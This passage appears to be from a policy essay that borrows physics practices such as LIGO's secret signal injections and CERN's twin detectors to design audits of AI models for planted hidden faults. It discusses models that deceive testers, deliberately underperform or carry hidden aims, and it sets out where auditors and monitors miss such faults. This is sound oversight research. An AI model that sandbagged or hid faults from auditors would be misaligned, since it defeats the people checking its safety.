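Two plans would separate the people who run an AI project from the people who oversee it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a single project under the US government, without arguing for or against one. It recommends an internal audit office and a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage, separate from the staff who manage that risk. Technical staff could also dissent formally and anonymously, with a stand-in arguing their case, whereas OPERA's dissenting group leaders could only decline to sign the paper. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes two independent boards of experts to oversee its version of the laboratory. A board that reads reports can find weak arguments, but someone else has to make a second measurement.

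Chatham House, a British policy institute, suggests that a joint laboratory could arrange access to leading AI systems so that researchers could test and compare them. That role is closer to that of ICARUS than to that of the collider, and countries would not have to merge their AI projects.

Many of these proposals for a joint AI laboratory are modeled on CERN but leave out its second detector, which lets two teams check each other's results. The laboratory's founding treaty could provide an equivalent at little extra cost by guaranteeing two examining teams. It is also disputed whether countries should merge their projects at all. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* tentatively argues against a merger because one project would concentrate too much power. A merger would also remove rival developers' reason to look for flaws in each other's systems.

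### Who would hold the envelope

A company can plant faults without outside help, but it can't copy LIGO's procedure exactly. LIGO's analysts could find a planted signal, learn that it was fake and go on using the rest of the data. A model with a planted fault is a different model from the one the company wants to release, so an audit of it does not count as an audit of the release model. If the company planted the fault in the release model and then tried to train it away, nobody could be sure that the fault was gone.

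The organizers would therefore have to give the auditors several copies under code names. Suppose there are three, the genuine candidate for release and two that have had extra training. For each of those two, a coin toss decides whether that training plants a fault or makes a harmless change that might look suspicious. A quarter of the time there is no planted fault, half the time there is one, and a quarter of the time there are two. The auditors can't assume that the first bad result is a plant, and they can't pass the exercise by reporting a fault in every copy. This roughly triples the work, although much of a modern audit is automatic.

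LIGO's director carried the envelope himself. An AI company's chief executive would be a poor choice for this role, because the exercise partly tests whether a bad verdict reaches the person who decides on the release and whether that person acts on it. An executive who knew which copies had planted faults could not take part honestly. The chair of an independent board committee would be better, and an embedded evaluator could also do it, unless the evaluator's own team was being tested.

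Secrecy would be harder to keep than at LIGO. Training a copy leaves traces in files and computing budgets, and staff who use the genuine model every day could recognize it. A company can ask its staff to promise not to look, as LIGO did, and also log who opens the training records. The auditors would have to stop using the candidate in their own work until they gave their verdict.

The holder should open the envelope after the auditors have signed their verdict and management has written down its decision. Two safeguards seem necessary. If anyone finds signs that a model is doing real damage, the holder must say at once whether this is part of the exercise. The system that publishes models should also accept only the genuine candidate, identified by a code calculated from its weights. LIGO forgot a signal it had planted in 2007 without causing harm, but a company that lost track of a faulty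 copy might release it to the public.

LIGO stopped secret injections partly because the first detection, which they were meant to rehearse, had already happened. No developer has publicly reported a serious, deliberately hidden aim in a model it meant to release, so AI auditors are closer to LIGO's position in 2010, before that detection, than in 2016. Another of LIGO's reasons was that the Big Dog injection wasted telescope time and months of work. This applies less to AI, because an audit would take place anyway and a secret exercise would mostly add computing. LIGO also worried that a real event might arrive during an exercise. That danger is greater in AI, since staff might dismiss a real fault as a test. Secret exercises should therefore be rare, and most measurements should come from open tests.

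### What outsiders need, and three objections

An outside group that wants to check a safety claim needs more than a finished model and a way to send it messages. The cases suggest a fairly specific list:

- the exact model the company will release, along with versions saved earlier in training
- permission to train a copy briefly, which was the best way to undo deliberate underperformance in the British auditing game
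- the training data, and full records of how employees and test agents have used the model
- conversations with staff, who know where the records are thin
- the right to publish an unwelcome result

DAMA's critics had no such access for two decades.

Companies object on security grounds, because a thief could copy a model's weights and every additional person with access increases that risk. The usual reply is that evaluators can work on the company's own computers and never take a copy away, as an auditor would with a bank's records. This solves most of the problem but makes evaluators somewhat less independent, because they depend on the company's machines and on whichever tools it lets them install. An outside tester's own set-up can also fail, as Irregular's did.

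Trade secrets are harder to deal with. A company can let evaluators publish that a model deceived its testers without revealing anything about how it was trained, so secrecy doesn't justify suppressing the finding. Explaining the finding may require revealing more. CDF could explain its bump only by describing how it calibrated jets, and a developer may have to describe its training methods to explain a misaligned model. Evaluators could give the full explanation to a regulator or a board committee and publish a shorter one that notes wherever a redaction affects the conclusion, though outside readers would have to trust those notes.

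The strongest objection is that these checks are too slow. Anthropic published a system card about once a month last summer, and at that pace a check as long as Apollo's four months at OpenAI would span about four releases. Evaluators who start only when a model is finished will always be late. With standing access, they can prepare their tools during training and then test mainly what has changed. Many claims, such as that monitors cover all internal use, are also more about the company than any one model, and a new release doesn't make them out of date. Some checks will still take longer than the company wants to wait, though OPERA needed only weeks to remeasure its fibre.

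### What companies have promised, and what Illinois requires

The one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists the four layers of control that the six companies promised: monitoring of their models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. That committee could keep the secret record of which test signals were planted, as LIGO did with its sealed envelope. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, though the companies have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) adds that a new federal task force has 120 days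 from early October to report on the risks and opportunities of AI.

Illinois has gone further. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the act, which the governor signed on 6 July, made Illinois the third state after California and New York to regulate the safety of large AI developers, and the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit, from 2028, to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Its rules on access and independence are quite strict:

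- The auditor may see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes.
- The company may limit note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to work on its premises.
- Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result.
- The company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days and describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it.

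The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business group like the one between Anthropic and Accenture would disqualify an auditor.

The audit checks whether each company has written and followed its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, as the act requires, so a company could pass by following a weak one. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which brings the auditor closer to the safety claims themselves, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An honest miss, like the one in Anthropic's internal tests this summer, would probably be exempt. The exemption is fair as law, but it means the public will not learn from the audit how often a company's tests miss things.

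### What a clean audit is worth

If a company adopted these checks, how much a clean result should reassure it would depend heavily on whether natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones.

Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden fault, so 100 of 1,000 models are faulty. Suppose also that the auditors found 75% of planted faults in exercises, do equally well on natural ones, and never raise a false alarm. They catch 75 of the faulty models and pass the other 25, along with all 900 sound ones. Since 25 of the 925 models that pass are faulty, passing the audit lowers the probability that a model is faulty from 10% to 2.7%.

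If the auditors catch only 40% of natural faults (an illustrative figure, like the 10%), they pass 60 faulty models and 900 sound ones, so the risk after a clean audit is 60 out of 960, or about 6%. The company would see the same clean report in both cases.

The next table adds a second team. Its last row assumes that 20 of the 100 faulty models have a fault that neither team can detect.

| Chance that a model is faulty after it passes | Each team finds 75% | Each team finds 40% |
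|---|---|---|
| One team | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| Two fully independent teams | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Two teams with a shared blind spot | 2.2% | 4.3% |

One team that finds 75% of faults does better than two independent teams that each find 40%. A company with money for only one improvement should therefore probably spend it on better methods before hiring a second team. The exception is a company that has no idea how good its methods are, because a disagreement between two teams would at least show that one of them is missing something. If the teams share a blind spot, a second team adds much less when the first is good, because the first has already found most of what anyone can find.

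If the auditors also wrongly flag one in ten sound models, they raise 90 false alarms for every 75 real ones at the higher detection rate, and 90 for every 40 at the lower. Most alarms would be false at either rate, and managers would soon doubt them.

### Where physics may be the wrong model

Someone who runs an AI company could accept this arithmetic and still think physics is a misleading guide, and the best reason is commercial pressure. ATLAS and CMS were racing for a discovery, and a physicist who found a mistake in the other team's result would have gained by it. Most AI safety claims are claims that nothing is wrong, and hardly anyone at the company gains by overturning one. A serious fault delays the product, costs revenue and may give a competitor the lead. Two internal teams with separate tools would still share an interest in a clean result. Bengio saw commercial pressure as a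 conflict of interest and wanted nonprofit laboratories for that reason.

Being wrong in public also had less serious consequences in physics. Two people lost their posts over OPERA's mistake, but it harmed nobody else. Physicists can therefore publish first and let others correct the record over the following years. A correction two years after a company releases a dangerous model is not much use.

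Better organization can only partly counter commercial pressure. A company can pay auditors for the faults they find, have them report to the board, and let outsiders publish, but it can also change those rules when they become expensive. Commercial pressure is therefore the most serious objection, and the main argument for checks that a company can't cancel, such as a legal duty or independently funded evaluators.

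Another objection is that AI models keep changing. The Higgs boson has the same mass now as in 2012, so ATLAS and CMS could keep adding data and combine their results years later. ANAIS needed six years of data to test DAMA's claim, and few AI models stay in use for that long. By the time outsiders have replicated a result, the company may have replaced the model. This is a good argument against copying the timetable of physics, but a weaker one against adopting its practices, because training methods, test software and habits carry over from one model to the next. For instance, a careful study of the password-guessing fault in any one Claude model would have been useful for the others.

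AI also has no agreed standard like five sigma. Physicists can calculate or measure how often background alone would produce a signal, but nobody can count hidden faults in AI models in the same way. What counts as "low risk" therefore depends on the judgment of a company's staff. Without a threshold fixed in advance, two teams could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether to release the model.

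AI developers have no settled standard, and neither did LIGO's members until they argued over the Big Dog. Developers could begin with a rough one, such as a required detection rate on a large set of planted faults that outsiders choose and keep secret, and a limit on false alarms. The outsiders would have to replace the faults regularly, because developers would learn to find the ones they had seen. The detection rate would still apply only to the kinds of faults somebody had thought to plant.
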